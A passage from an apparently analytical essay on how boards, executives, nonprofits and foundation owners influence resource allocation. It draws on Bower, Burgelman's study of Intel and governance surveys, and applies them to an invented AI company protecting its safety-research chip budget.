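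The interviews are good evidence that directors can affect a plan before they vote on it, which minutes would tend to leave out. It is harder to tell from them how much money is reallocated as a result. A better test would compare the budget that executives first drafted with the one they sent to the board after talking to its members.

### How a project gets to the top

The chief executive in the invented company chose which plan the directors saw, but other people had already narrowed her options. Joseph Bower, of Harvard Business School, described how this happens in *Managing the Resource Allocation Process* (1970), after following investment projects through a large, diversified company. He was more interested in where proposals came from, while finance textbooks of the time treated capital budgeting as ranking proposals by expected return.

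In Bower's account, a project begins when the people who run a particular business notice a gap between what it needs to do and what it can do. A plant manager might see that sales will exceed capacity in two years. She and her engineers then choose the technology and size and estimate the costs, a stage Bower called definition. They know far more about these things than anyone at headquarters, and by the time they have a cost estimate, they have already rejected most of the alternatives.

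The project next needs a sponsor, usually the manager of a whole division, whose support Bower called "impetus." The sponsor puts his reputation behind the forecasts, so he avoids projects that might spoil his record. He also has a good idea of what his superiors like. Since he sends up only the projects he is ready to defend, top management approves most of what it sees. In Fama and Jensen's terms the sponsor is still managing the decision, but he has a good deal of real authority over which projects get money.

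Top managers have their greatest influence through what Bower called structural context, which includes how the company divides itself into units, measures results and rewards people. Suppose a division earns $20 million a year on $100 million of capital, and headquarters judges its manager on that 20% return. A new plant would cost $50 million, earn nothing for two years, and then earn $15 million a year, a 30% return. If the manager sponsors it, his division's return falls to about 13% for two years before rising to about 23%. If he expects to change jobs within two years, he will probably tell the plant manager to wait, and headquarters will never hear about a project it would have liked.

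A board that wants different proposals can therefore get further by asking how the company measures its managers than by studying the proposals more closely. It also needs to know which measures people believe will affect their careers, since these may not be the ones in the official pay policy. Bower's evidence comes from a single company, so it can't establish how often sponsors filter out good projects. But his account explains how directors and a chief executive can approve every large investment and still have little influence over what people propose.

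### How Intel left the memory business

Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor who extended Bower's model, found an example at the chip maker Intel. The company began by making memory chips, and its most important product was dynamic random access memory (DRAM), which holds the data a computer is working on. According to *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (Burgelman, 1991), Intel invented DRAM and had historically seen itself as "the DRAM company."

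Intel also made microprocessors, which carry out a computer's instructions. That business grew out of an order from a Japanese calculator company, and for years it served various small markets. Japanese manufacturers learned to make DRAM chips cheaply and well, and DRAM prices fell. Microprocessors kept much higher margins, and demand for them grew after IBM chose one of Intel's for its first personal computer.

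Both products competed for space in Intel's factories, which make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. When space was short, Intel's rule was to give additional capacity to the product with the highest margin per wafer, meaning the price of a wafer's chips minus the cost of making them.

A hypothetical factory illustrates the effect of such a rule. It can process 10,000 wafers a month, and it earns a margin of $3,000 per wafer on microprocessors and $1,000 on memory chips. Customers will buy as much memory as the factory can make, but at first they want only 2,000 wafers' worth of microprocessors.

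| Demand for microprocessors, in wafers | Wafers for microprocessors | Wafers for memory | Total monthly margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | $14 million |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | $20 million |
| 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | $28 million |

By following the rule every month, the factory's planners double its margin. They also shift the company's main business from memory to microprocessors, although nobody has proposed that change to the chief executive or the board.

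By about 1982, Intel's microprocessors and related chips brought in more revenue than its memory chips. Its share of the DRAM market eventually fell to 3% or 4%. But *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) reports that at the end of 1984, top management still had to decide whether to leave the DRAM business. It decided to leave in 1985, about three years after the other chips had overtaken memory in revenue.

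Accounts that focus on Intel's leaders instead present the exit from memory chips as a brave decision by two executives who faced an unpleasant fact. Commoncog, a business website, quotes Andy Grove, Intel's president at the time, recalling that even after ten years and about a dozen competitors, "Intel still stood for memories." Grove also described asking Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that the new chief executive would get Intel out of memory chips.

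Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, also treats the exit as a decision by Intel's leaders, but adds that it was easier because the microprocessor business was profitable and growing. This makes the two versions easier to combine, because the capacity rule had helped to build that business. By 1985 the leaders were therefore giving up much less than they would have been a few years earlier.

The rule applied to factory space but not to research, and Intel kept spending about as much on DRAM research as on microprocessor research while DRAM production shrank. There was an argument for this, since the memory engineers led the company in making smaller and more efficient chips. But research spending was out of line with production, and Intel's leaders had to correct that themselves because the rule could not.

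It is hard to know how much the rule changed the outcome. Japanese competitors were making better and cheaper chips, so Intel might have had to leave the memory business under any rule. If memory had been guaranteed a share of the factories, Intel would probably have stayed longer, lost more money, and had fewer microprocessors to sell when personal computers took off. The rule may therefore have affected when Intel left and its condition at the time more than whether it left.

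Intel's leaders regained control after 1985. Grove directed the whole company towards microprocessors for personal computers and turned down projects that didn't fit. But attention to margins later led Intel to miss the market for phone chips, which became enormous. When Apple wanted a chip for the first iPhone, Intel's financial analysts expected phone chips to earn too little. A rule based on margins works well when today's margins are a good guide to what the company should do next, but it favours products that already sell well over those that might later.

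### An allocation rule for AI chips

A similar rule at the invented AI company could undo a decision the board thought it had made. Safety research has 5,000 of the company's 50,000 chips, or 10%. Suppose the board doubles the budget for chips, and the executives who meet on Mondays assign the 50,000 new ones to the projects expected to earn the most revenue per chip. Safety research is expected to earn none, so it keeps its 5,000 chips and its share falls to 5%, then to 2.5% if the company doubles its chips again under the same rule. A report that listed only cuts would not show this decline.

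The executives might not think of this as a rule. They could settle each dispute in favour of the team with the nearest product launch, which would have much the same effect and be harder for directors to discover. Unlike Intel's factory planners, they could also make exceptions whenever they liked. The chief executive might not notice the pattern either if she saw only individual requests.

Where a company does have a rule, directors can supervise it more easily than a year of Monday meetings. The rule may fit on one page and change only once or twice a year, and directors don't need to understand each experiment to see that a project with no revenue will always come last. They could approve the rule along with the budget and ask management to calculate each team's share if the number of chips doubled.

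## Surveys and statistical studies of boards, chief executives and investment

Bower followed projects through one company and Burgelman studied Intel, so neither could show how most companies divide their money. Surveys and statistical studies cover hundreds or thousands of companies. They reveal more about executives than about boards, partly because companies publish who runs them and how much they invest, but seldom what their directors asked for.

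### Who decides, according to executives

In February 2006, Graham, Harvey and Puri asked top executives how much they shared five kinds of decision with the rest of the management team (*Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms*, 2015). Executives answered on a scale from 1, if they made the decision alone, to 7, if others made it. The survey drew replies from 1,017 chief executives and 549 finance chiefs of American companies, and from several hundred executives in Europe and Asia. Most of the American chief executives ran private companies, and the median company had sales of $62 million.

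Chief executives were least likely to delegate decisions about mergers and acquisitions. On these, 46.5% answered 1 or 2, compared with 38% for dividing capital among divisions and 36% for capital investment. Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to how much chief executives know about each decision. A chief executive probably knows more than her subordinates about a possible merger, but less about whether a plant needs new machines.

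This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, but the differences are small. The average answer was 2.9 for mergers and 3.0 for each of the other four decisions. Only 2.5% of chief executives said they had little part in investment decisions, the lowest share for any of the five decisions. About six in ten answered in the middle of the scale, so most share investment decisions.

Chief executives delegated more when they had more to supervise. At companies with sales above $1 billion, the odds that a chief executive fell into a higher category of delegation were about double those at smaller companies. If a chief executive at a smaller company had an even chance of being in the higher category, one at a larger company would have about a two-in-three chance. The odds were about 50% higher at companies with more than two lines of business. Chief executives whose companies had recently made several acquisitions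 also delegated more of their investment decisions, probably because they were busy absorbing the acquired businesses. Together, the characteristics that Graham and colleagues measured explained only a small part of the variation among chief executives.

Executives in the survey also rated how much various factors mattered in dividing capital among divisions. The table gives the share of American executives who called each factor important or very important. Net present value is what a project's future cash is worth today, minus its cost.

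| Factor | Chief executives | Finance chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by net present value | 79% | 70% |
| Divisional manager's reputation for delivering | 71% | 66% |
| Divisional manager's confidence in the project | 69% | 62% |
| Return on the division's earlier projects | 51% | 64% |
| Senior management's "gut feel" | 48% | 37% |
| Corporate politics | 10% | 23% |

Finance chiefs were more than twice as likely as chief executives to acknowledge that politics mattered, and a chief executive may well notice it later than anyone else. Giving weight to a manager's reputation could hurt research whose results are slow or hard to recognise, because its manager has few finished projects to point to.

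### Approval limits and divisional budgets

Hoang and colleagues asked more detailed questions of a smaller group, the finance chiefs of 115 European companies with several lines of business. They sent out the questionnaire in April 2010, but the results appeared in 2024.

Almost all these companies (97%) kept major investment decisions at headquarters, and almost all required divisions to get approval for projects above a set threshold. The median threshold was €500,000 overall, €100,000 among companies with sales of up to €1 billion, and €2 million among larger ones. At the invented AI company, one week of the March chip loan was worth about $1.6 million, so a €500,000 threshold that covered transfers as well as new spending would have required approval for the loan.

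Below the threshold, divisions spent from their own budgets. On average, 39% of capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. When the board of such a company ratifies the annual total, it therefore approves a large amount of spending on projects that even the chief executive will not review. The share was 32% where the finance chief reported serious conflicts of interest with divisional managers, and 44% elsewhere. The models of delegation predict this difference, although a single survey can't establish that the conflicts caused the tighter control.

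The median headquarters received 20 proposals a year, and headquarters approved 78% of proposals on average. The 22% refusal rate is about nine times the rate at which the Israeli boards refused all or part of a proposal. The companies and decisions differed too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that executives do much of the refusing before proposals reach the directors.

Headquarters has good reason to refuse, since only about a third of the finance chiefs considered divisional forecasts fairly reliable and about half said they were too optimistic. To encourage honest forecasting, 73% relied heavily on linking divisional managers' bonuses to the results of the whole company, 69% on demanding information that headquarters could check, and 53% on requiring a rate of return above the true cost of capital. Only 44% put much weight on auditing projects afterwards. A board could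 easily use this last method by asking, a year after approving a plan, how the company had used the money.

The finance chiefs also put more weight on judgement than on financial formulas. 83% of them rated headquarters' own strategic information as very important, and 79% said the same of divisional managers' abilities and of the company's capacity to carry out the project with its existing people and knowledge. About 70% rated net present value as very important. A board paper that gives only expected returns may therefore omit the main reasons one project got money and another didn't.

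Some companies also rationed capital. When conflicts of interest seemed large, they tended to limit a division's investment to the cash it generated. Under that rule, safety research would get no funding because it generates no cash.

The surveys show that executives make many allocation decisions on grounds that directors would have trouble checking, but neither survey is mainly about boards. Graham and colleagues asked about "the management team" and suggested the board's role as a subject for later research. Hoang and colleagues compared headquarters with divisions, and a finance chief who says that headquarters approves large projects may mean the chief executive, a committee of executives or the board.

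### Does a new chief executive change investment?

If so much depends on executives' judgement, a board might change how a company allocates resources by replacing the executive. The prediction that mission control works mainly through appointments, pay and reports relies on this. Testing whether a new executive changes the allocation is difficult because the manager's effect has to be separated from the company's. A drug maker, for example, will spend heavily on research whatever its chief executive believes.

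Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, dealt with this by following managers who moved. Their sample covered slightly more than 500 top executives who spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. They then estimated an equation of the form

*yᵢₜ* = *αₜ* + *γᵢ* + *βXᵢₜ* + *λ* + *εᵢₜ*.

Here *yᵢₜ* is a measure such as the research spending of company *i* in year *t*. *αₜ* captures whatever affected all companies that year, *γᵢ* captures lasting features of the company, and *Xᵢₜ* its current size and finances. The remaining terms are *λ*, the effect associated with particular executives, and an error. Suppose one company normally spends 5% of its assets on research and another 9%. If they spend 7% and 11% when the same woman runs each, and nothing else has changed, her *λ* is 2 percentage points.

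The next table shows how much of the variation the equation accounted for, with an adjustment for the number of variables in it.

| Measure | Without executives | Adding chief executives | Adding other top executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Research spending | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |

Lasting features of the company and its circumstances explained most of the variation in investment and research spending. For research spending, chief executives added one percentage point to the share of variation explained, and finance chiefs and other senior managers together added four. A board that replaces only the chief executive may therefore leave in place other managers who matter at least as much to the research budget.

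Small percentages can hide large differences between executives. The ratio of capital investment to existing plant and equipment averaged about 0.30. An executive at the 75th percentile was associated with a ratio 0.20 higher than one at the 25th percentile.

Bertrand and Schoar also tested whether managers kept their habits when they changed companies. If research spending at a manager's first company was one point higher than the equation predicted without accounting for her, it tended to be 0.65 points higher at her second. For capital investment, the figure was 0.05 points. Their evidence for a personal style is much stronger for research than for capital investment, even though executives appeared to matter for both in the first test. They then repeated the test as if each manager had joined her second company three years earlier than she did. The figure for research fell to 0.09, so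 most of the change came after she arrived.

These studies don't claim to measure managers' causal effect, because companies don't choose executives at random. A board that has decided to expand research may hire someone known for doing so. Spending would then rise after she arrived, but she would have carried out the board's wishes more than her own. This matters less for control of the mission than for theories of leadership, because in either case the board changed the allocation by choosing her, unless it could have got the same change by asking the old chief executive.

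### Departures that nobody planned

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, looked for changes of chief executive that the board had not chosen, such as those caused by a sudden death. The timing of such a change has nothing to do with a new strategy. If chief executives have strong personal styles, investment should still change, because the successor will bring a different style.

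*Managers Who Lack Style*, a summary by three economists posted by Small (2011), describes an earlier version of their study, which used 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. They looked at companies whose chief executive left because of death, poor health or, in parts of the analysis, ordinary retirement. They found no significant abnormal change afterwards in investment, asset growth, debt or profitability.

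The published version focuses on how much policies varied after a departure, because an average can hide changes in opposite directions. If one successor raised investment by five points and another cut it by five, the average change would be zero. If successors had strong styles of their own, the changes would be unusually large in both directions. Fee and colleagues did not find unusually large changes after unplanned departures, but they did after departures related to the company's situation, such as dismissals.

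Fee and colleagues also conclude, contrary to Bertrand and Schoar, that managers don't carry their styles from one employer to another, and that the standard test for such effects is unsuitable. One problem with such tests is that corporate policies drift slowly. Anyone who divides twenty years of a company's research spending into four blocks, and labels each with a manager's name, will probably find that the blocks differ even if the managers had no effect. Bertrand and Schoar compared managers' first and second jobs partly to address this problem, but the two teams still disagree about whether managers take their styles with them.

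If research habits do follow executives, a trust that wants more safety research can learn a good deal from a candidate's record. If they don't, the trust would do better to tell candidates what it wants and judge their answers.

The finding about unplanned departures is good evidence against very strong personal styles but weaker evidence against modest ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose investment normally changes from one period to the next with a standard deviation of 10 points, and successors add a personal effect with a standard deviation of 3 points. The combined standard deviation is √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4. With 200 unplanned departures, the measured standard deviation would often fall anywhere between 9 and 11 by chance alone, so a researcher would probably miss the effect. A personal effect of 5 points would raise the combined standard deviation to 11.2, which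 she would have a fair chance of detecting.

The studies are easier to reconcile on the role of the board. When a successful chief executive dies, the directors may want to keep the same strategy and look for someone who will continue it, so policy hardly changes. When they dismiss a chief executive, they often want a different strategy. But a company in trouble might cut investment whoever ran it, so the trouble could cause both the dismissal and the cut. Fee and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the changes were larger where the board could probably choose from a deeper pool of candidates, which would be odd if the trouble alone explained them. They interpret this as evidence that a chief executive's style has real effects, which the board anticipates when it chooses.

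That reading fits the prediction about appointments quite well but also limits it, because a new chief executive should change the allocation mainly when the directors know what change they want. A trust that replaced a departing chief executive with the most impressive candidate available, without much thought about how she would divide chips and staff, should expect the allocation to change very little.

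### Do boards change research spending?

In theory, directors who watch the chief executive more closely could also either help or harm research. They might stop her from cutting long-term research to meet this year's profit target. But close oversight reduces initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model, and a chief executive who fears interference may tell the board less.

Comparing research spending at companies with more and less independent boards can easily give the wrong answer, because a company's circumstances partly determine what kind of board it has. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half are thriving and spend 10% of their sales on research, and half are struggling and spend 4%, regardless of their boards. After poor results, investors have forced independent boards on 80 of the struggling companies, while only 30 of the thriving ones have them. Companies with independent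 boards would then spend an average of about 5.6% of sales on research, compared with 8.7% at the others, even though the boards had no effect on spending.

Companies with independent boards then spend an average of 5.6% on research, and the others spend 8.7%. Independent directors have no effect on research spending here, but someone who saw only these averages might conclude that they cut it by three percentage points. The bias can also make directors appear to increase research. If a company that is about to expand its laboratories invites two scientists to join its board, the scientists will appear to have caused the expansion.

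A researcher can remove the false effect in this example by comparing struggling companies only with one another. In practice, directors and investors often act on information she can't see. They may know that a drug is failing its trials six months before the accounts show it. Following the same company over time, as in Bertrand and Schoar's equation, controls for its permanent features, but boards tend to change just when something else has changed too. Success can also change a board, as Hermalin and Weisbach's model shows, and it funds research as well.

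Statistical studies of executives don't fill this gap. Bertrand and Schoar compared companies by how much of their stock large shareholders held, and found that executives associated with better performance were more likely to work where governance was stronger. But their source had no information on board composition.

### The amount of research and its direction

Even a perfect estimate of a board's effect on research spending could leave out what a mission-controlled board cares about most. At the invented company, Plans A and B cost the same, so a study of total research spending would not show that Plan B doubles safety research. It would show a large fall under Plan C, although safety research is the same as under Plan A. It would also not show the March chip loan.

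Published accounts are a poor guide even to a company's total research spending. Bertrand and Schoar had usable figures on it for only about two-thirds of the company-years for which they had data on acquisitions, because companies didn't report it consistently. The total can also rise because researchers' salaries have gone up, or fall because chips have become cheaper, with no change in what anyone is working on.

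Patents describe particular inventions, so researchers can use them to learn something about the direction of a company's research. But they are a biased sample, since a company has more reason to patent a product feature than a method of testing whether a model is dangerous. For an AI company, a monthly table of chip use by team would be a better measure, but outsiders would rarely see it. A study might therefore find that a trust had no effect on research spending when the trust had changed the work a good deal, or find an effect on spending when the work had changed little.

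### What laws and sudden departures can reveal

A change in the law can help researchers deal with the fact that boards are not chosen at random. Suppose a new law requires every company to have a majority of outside directors. Some companies already comply, and the rest must change their boards whether or not their situation calls for it. Over the next three years, research spending falls from 6% to 5% of sales at the companies that had to change, and from 8% to 7.5% at those that didn't. The estimated effect of the new boards is the difference between the two declines, a fall of half a percentage point.

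This removes the main bias in the earlier example, because nobody made these companies add outside directors in response to their own poor results. It assumes research in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That may be wrong if the companies without outside directors were mostly young and run by their founders. Legislators also tend to act after scandals and change several rules at once. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for instance, gave audit committees new duties, which could have affected spending.

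The result would apply to companies that had so far preferred insiders. They might comply by appointing friends of the chief executive who met the legal definition of an outsider, and a small effect would then show little about truly independent directors. Most importantly, such a law changes how independent the directors are, but they still serve the same shareholders, so it offers only indirect evidence about a board that serves a different purpose.

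When a chief executive dies suddenly, the timing of the change doesn't depend on the company's plans, but the board still chooses the successor. Studies of sudden deaths therefore measure the combined effect of losing one chief executive and getting the replacement the directors preferred. Such deaths are also rare and disruptive. An interim chief executive may postpone large projects for six months, and a researcher could mistake the delay for a difference in management style.

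Betzer, Lee and colleagues used 164 sudden deaths and 345 other departures unrelated to performance to study chief executives with broad general experience. Share prices reacted worse when the person leaving had broader experience, and the reactions reflected later changes in operating performance. Chief executives can therefore matter to shareholders even if investment doesn't shift much when they leave. The result concerns the company's value, so it doesn't show whether a different chief executive would have divided the research budget differently.

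The death of a director would be a similar test for boards, though a weak one, since it removes only one member in ten. A trust that gained its majority on a date fixed years earlier would be a better test of mission control, because the timing would not depend on the company's current research plans or on a recent quarrel between directors and executives. But the executives would know the date and might change the allocation of chips a year in advance to please the new directors, so a researcher would need to start measuring well before the trust took control.

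## Evidence from nonprofits and foundation-owned companies

The companies in the statistical studies had shareholders who could vote out the directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and a foundation-owned company's controlling shareholder has no owner. If boards leave the division of resources to executives mainly because shareholders prefer it, boards in these organisations should behave differently.

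### What nonprofit boards do

In 2005 the Urban Institute, an American policy research organisation, asked the chief executives of charities how active their boards were. *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) reports answers from 5,115 charities, 41% of those surveyed. For each task, the table shows how many chief executives called their board "very active" and how many rated its performance as only fair or poor.

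| Task | Very active | Fair or poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a paid chief executive | 54% | 26% |
| Financial oversight | 52% | 18% |
| Setting policy | 52% | 21% |
| Planning for the future | 44% | 30% |
| Monitoring programmes and services | 32% | 29% |
| Fundraising | 29% | 51% |
| Monitoring the board's own performance | 17% | 51% |

Charity directors, who have no shareholders, thus concentrate on much the same work as company directors. They watch the finances and judge the chief executive, but fewer than a third closely follow the programmes the charity spends its money on. In 24% of charities the board was not even somewhat active in monitoring programmes, and 26% of boards did not check at least every two years whether the organisation was accomplishing its mission.

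Even these figures probably overstate boards' oversight. Ostrower warns that people tend to describe their own organisations favourably, and "financial oversight" could mean rewriting the budget or just reading the accounts carefully.

Once a charity had a paid chief executive, its board was less active in monitoring programmes and more active in overseeing finances and evaluating the chief executive. Ostrower's explanation is that a professional takes over responsibility for the organisation and the board turns to supervising that person. This is close to the prediction that a mission-controlled board affects resources mainly through the executives it chooses. It also means that directors know less about the programmes once someone else runs them.

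Several other results bear on how a trust might choose directors. Boards were less active in almost every task when charities looked for new board members among the friends of existing ones. They were also less active in financial oversight and policy when the chief executive had a vote on the board, which supports Fama and Jensen's view that donors should want few insiders on the board. They were more active in financial oversight, planning, policy and monitoring programmes when the charity's members elected at least one director. Directors may work harder when they have to answer to somebody outside the boardroom, and a trust could have the same effect on the directors it elects. But the elections may not be the cause, because members who vote may also be the kind who ask questions, whatever the election rules.

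Only 2% of the charities paid their directors. Paid directors attended more meetings, but their boards were no more active in financial oversight, planning, monitoring programmes or evaluating the chief executive. This comparison is a weak test of the idea that directors without a financial stake monitor less, because a fee for attending doesn't rise when the organisation does well.

The finance expert Dan Prives objected that small organisations dominated the sample, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Board Study Slanted Too Much Toward Smaller Charities* (2007). Nearly 85% of the organisations sampled spent less than $2 million a year. Ostrower had weighted her results to reflect the mix of American charities, most of which are small, so the figures describe the typical charity reasonably well but are a poor guide to an organisation like the OpenAI nonprofit. Boards of larger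 charities were generally more active in financial oversight and planning, so the table probably understates what directors of the largest charities do.

The most recent survey comes from BoardSource, an American organisation that advises nonprofit boards. Its *Overview of LWI Participants* (2026) describes a sample of 468 public charities, 40% of them with an income below $1 million a year. Their boards consistently rated themselves strong in looking after the mission and the finances, and weaker in strategy and fundraising. This broadly agrees with Ostrower, but the evidence is poorer. BoardSource's *Survey collection* (2026) explains that any chief executive or board chair could choose to answer and that those who did received a governance toolkit, so boards that neglect their work are unlikely to have taken part.

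Boards can also rate their oversight highly while knowing little about their organisations' work. Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026) reports that in the survey's previous round, boards rated themselves strongest in oversight and stewardship of the mission but spent too little time learning about their organisations' programmes.

### Carver's ends and means

Some nonprofit boards, on principle, let staff decide how to use resources. John Carver, an American consultant, set out the best-known version of this doctrine, which he called Policy Governance, in *Boards That Make a Difference* (1990).

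In Carver's model, the board first defines the organisation's "ends", meaning what good it should do, for whom, and at what cost. Everything else is a "means", which the chief executive chooses. The board limits her choice only by writing down the means she may not use because they would be imprudent or unethical. She may act on any reasonable interpretation of what the board has written, and the board judges her by comparing reports with its policies.

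Carver applied this to budgets too. He thought directors who review and approve a budget are mostly reacting to someone else's document, and would govern better by stating in advance what would make a budget unacceptable. In Fama and Jensen's terms, a standing rule largely replaces ratification, and the board still monitors.

Oakland Community College's *Monitoring CEO Performance* shows how a board can monitor its chief executive through scheduled reports. The chief executive reports on "Ends" every September, financial conditions every October, planning every May, and the treatment of students and employees every two years. The board records whether it accepts each report and uses that record in its annual evaluation of the chief executive.

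The doctrine would have given the invented AI company's directors more control than it seems to, mainly through limits. An end such as "people can use advanced AI without serious harm" would not have decided between Plan A and Plan B, since the chief executive could reasonably defend either one under it. But the board could also have set a limit requiring that safety research's share of the company's chips not fall below 10% in any month. The executives would then have broken the rule by making the March loan, which cut the share from 10% to 4%. They would also have broken it by letting the share drift down to 5% as every new chip went to other teams.

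Critics object most often to the line between ends and means. Barbara Taylor, Richard Chait and Thomas Holland argued in *The New Work of the Nonprofit Board* (1996) that boards and managers should work together on both policy and its implementation, because important questions don't divide neatly into the two. For example, whether a company uses a tenth or a fifth of its computing power for safety may be the clearest available sign of what it is trying to do, even though the decision looks like one about means.

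A second difficulty is information. At Oakland the listed method for these reports is "internal report", so the person under review largely supplies the evidence. The chief executive may also choose any reasonable interpretation of a policy, which gives them considerable real authority over what it means. Carver answered that the board can commission an outside check or inspect for itself whenever it likes, but a board that has trained itself to stay out of operations may not know when to do so. Researchers have produced little evidence that boards following the doctrine get better results than others.

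### Donors who direct spending

Donors can control spending without sitting on the board. Someone who gives a museum $5 million may require it to spend the money only on conservation, and the museum's managers usually need the donor's consent or a court's approval to change that purpose.

David Yermack uses the term "donor governance" for the control donors exert by restricting how their gifts are used. His summary of *Donor Governance and Financial Management in Prominent US Art Museums* reports that museums under strong donor restrictions shift their costs from administration to programmes. The restrictions also appear to make museums more stable, but they leave managers less flexible. None of the board surveys could show such a change in how an organisation divides its money. It is less certain that the restrictions cause the change, since donors who care about programmes may prefer museums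 that already spend little on administration.

A restriction works because it applies before anyone drafts a budget, so the donor doesn't have to discover a Plan B or vote down a Plan A. Its well-known weakness is that money is interchangeable. If a museum was going to spend $4 million a year on conservation anyway, a restricted gift of $3 million lets its managers move $3 million of unrestricted money elsewhere, and conservation still gets $4 million. A restricted gift of $6 million would raise conservation spending to at least $6 million.

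A nonprofit that controls an AI company could use the same method if it had money of its own. Suppose it gave the invented company $100 million for safety research. The executives could cut the company's own contribution from $200 million to $100 million, leaving the researchers no better off. To prevent this, the nonprofit would need to require that the company's own spending not fall, and somebody would have to check the accounts. The requirement should cover chips as well as dollars, because the March loan did not change the amount the company spent.

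### How a foundation controls a company

The closest established parallel to a mission-controlled AI company is a foundation-owned business. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) reports that such businesses are common in Northern Europe, particularly in Denmark. *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* (Thomsen) lists the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the engineering company Bosch and the brewer Carlsberg as companies controlled by nonprofit foundations.

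Foundation ownership usually begins when a founder gives a controlling block of shares to a foundation. The gift is permanent. The founder's descendants can't later inherit the shares or divide them up, as an article from Carlsbergfondet, the foundation behind Carlsberg, notes. The foundation itself has no owner. *Enterprise Foundations* (Thomsen and Kavadis, 2022) defines such foundations as independent, self-governing entities that own companies.

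Control then passes down through several bodies.

1. The foundation's board must serve the purpose in its charter. Often that means both developing the business over the long term and giving money to good causes, though some foundations also support the founder's family. The board typically chooses its own new members.
2. The foundation votes its shares at the company's general meeting and so elects most of the company's directors. In Denmark the employees of larger companies can elect some too.
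3. The company's board and executives divide the remaining decisions as in any other company, so the executives propose the budget and the board approves it.

The foundation is therefore one step further from the budget than an ordinary board is. This extra step can reduce what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, the probability that two parties prefer the same project. Suppose that, when choosing between two projects, the foundation and the company's board agree 80% of the time, and the board and the executives agree 70% of the time. If the disagreements are unrelated, the foundation and the executives agree only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

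### Do companies without owners perform badly?

Fama and Jensen's theory predicts trouble in companies whose top directors face neither a financial loss nor a takeover. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, therefore find it striking that many successful, well-established companies have long operated this way.

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) compared the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. The foundation-owned ones did slightly better than companies with personal owners or widely held shares. Later studies mostly found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others.

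Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long‐term owners*, concluded that foundation ownership leads to more long-term behaviour. Foundations keep their shares for longer than other owners, and their companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. A trust that wants to protect slow research would welcome most of this, although companies could be replacing managers less often out of either patience or neglect.

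Founders decide which companies end up with foundations, so, as with independent boards, a company's circumstances can distort these comparisons and even hide a real harm. Suppose a country has 100 excellent companies that earn 15% on their capital and 900 ordinary ones that earn 8%. The founders of 20 excellent companies and 20 ordinary ones set up foundations. If foundation ownership has no effect on returns, the foundation-owned group earns 11.5% on average and the rest about 8.6%. If it lowers returns by two percentage points, the group still earns 9.5% and looks slightly better than the rest.

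The similar profits count against the strongest version of the prediction about directors without a stake, though they don't prove that foundation ownership is harmless. If such directors let managers do as they liked, a century of foundation ownership would probably have ruined more of these companies.

Many foundation-owned companies also have features that an AI company may lack. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg sell shares to the public, so their boards see a daily share price and hear from outside investors. Their products have been on sale for generations, and it is fairly easy to tell whether a brewery is doing well.

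### Managerial distance

Some foundations govern their companies much more closely than others. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) used these differences in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* to study why foundation ownership works as well as it does. Comparing foundations avoids part of the selection problem, because every company in the sample had a founder or owner who chose foundation ownership.

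Hansmann and Thomsen's data cover 113 foundation-owned companies. *Virtual Ownership and Managerial Distance* (Hansmann 2012), an earlier version presented at a seminar in Toulouse, used 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Hansmann and Thomsen combined several features of how each foundation governs into a single measure, which they called managerial distance. It is high when the foundation's board stands apart from the company's management and low when the two are closely mixed.

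Foundation-owned companies performed better where there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this distance makes the board a "virtual owner". Its members see the company much as an outside investor would, through results and a few large decisions. Someone who helped plan a new factory, by contrast, may find it hard to admit that it was a mistake.

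The company's performance could also affect how involved the foundation is, instead of the other way around. A foundation has little reason to get involved when its company does well, but may send its own people in when the company does badly.

For a trust with a safety mission, the bigger problem is that no single figure shows whether an AI company is developing its models safely. A foundation that wants a profitable company can stay well away because the accounts contain most of what it needs to know. A distant trust would see revenue and release dates clearly, and might start to judge the company by them. To stay informed while keeping some distance, it could keep its own members out of management but ask for detailed reports from people who don't work for the chief executive.

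### Research inside and outside the company

There is little evidence to test the expectation that long-term ownership leads to more research. Novo Nordisk, which is controlled by a foundation, spent about 12% of its sales on research and development in 2020 and about 17% in 2024, when the total included a large write-off for a failed drug. Eli Lilly, its American rival in diabetes and obesity drugs, has no controlling owner and spent a larger share in 2024, about 24%. One pair of companies can't settle the question, and Novo Nordisk's research spending may simply not have kept up with its sales, which more than doubled over those four years.

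The foundation also pays for research outside the company, out of dividends and other investment income. In 2024 a Danish computing centre that it largely funded opened Gefion, a supercomputer with 1,528 Nvidia AI chips, for use by researchers and companies. The foundation could fund those chips without persuading Novo Nordisk's executives to give up any of their own budget. A nonprofit that receives money from an AI company can likewise fund independent safety researchers, and may find this easier than changing how the company treats its own safety researchers.

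### Novo Nordisk in 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds its shares in Novo Nordisk through an investment company, Novo Holdings. The foundation has about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes, so it can choose the directors whom shareholders elect.

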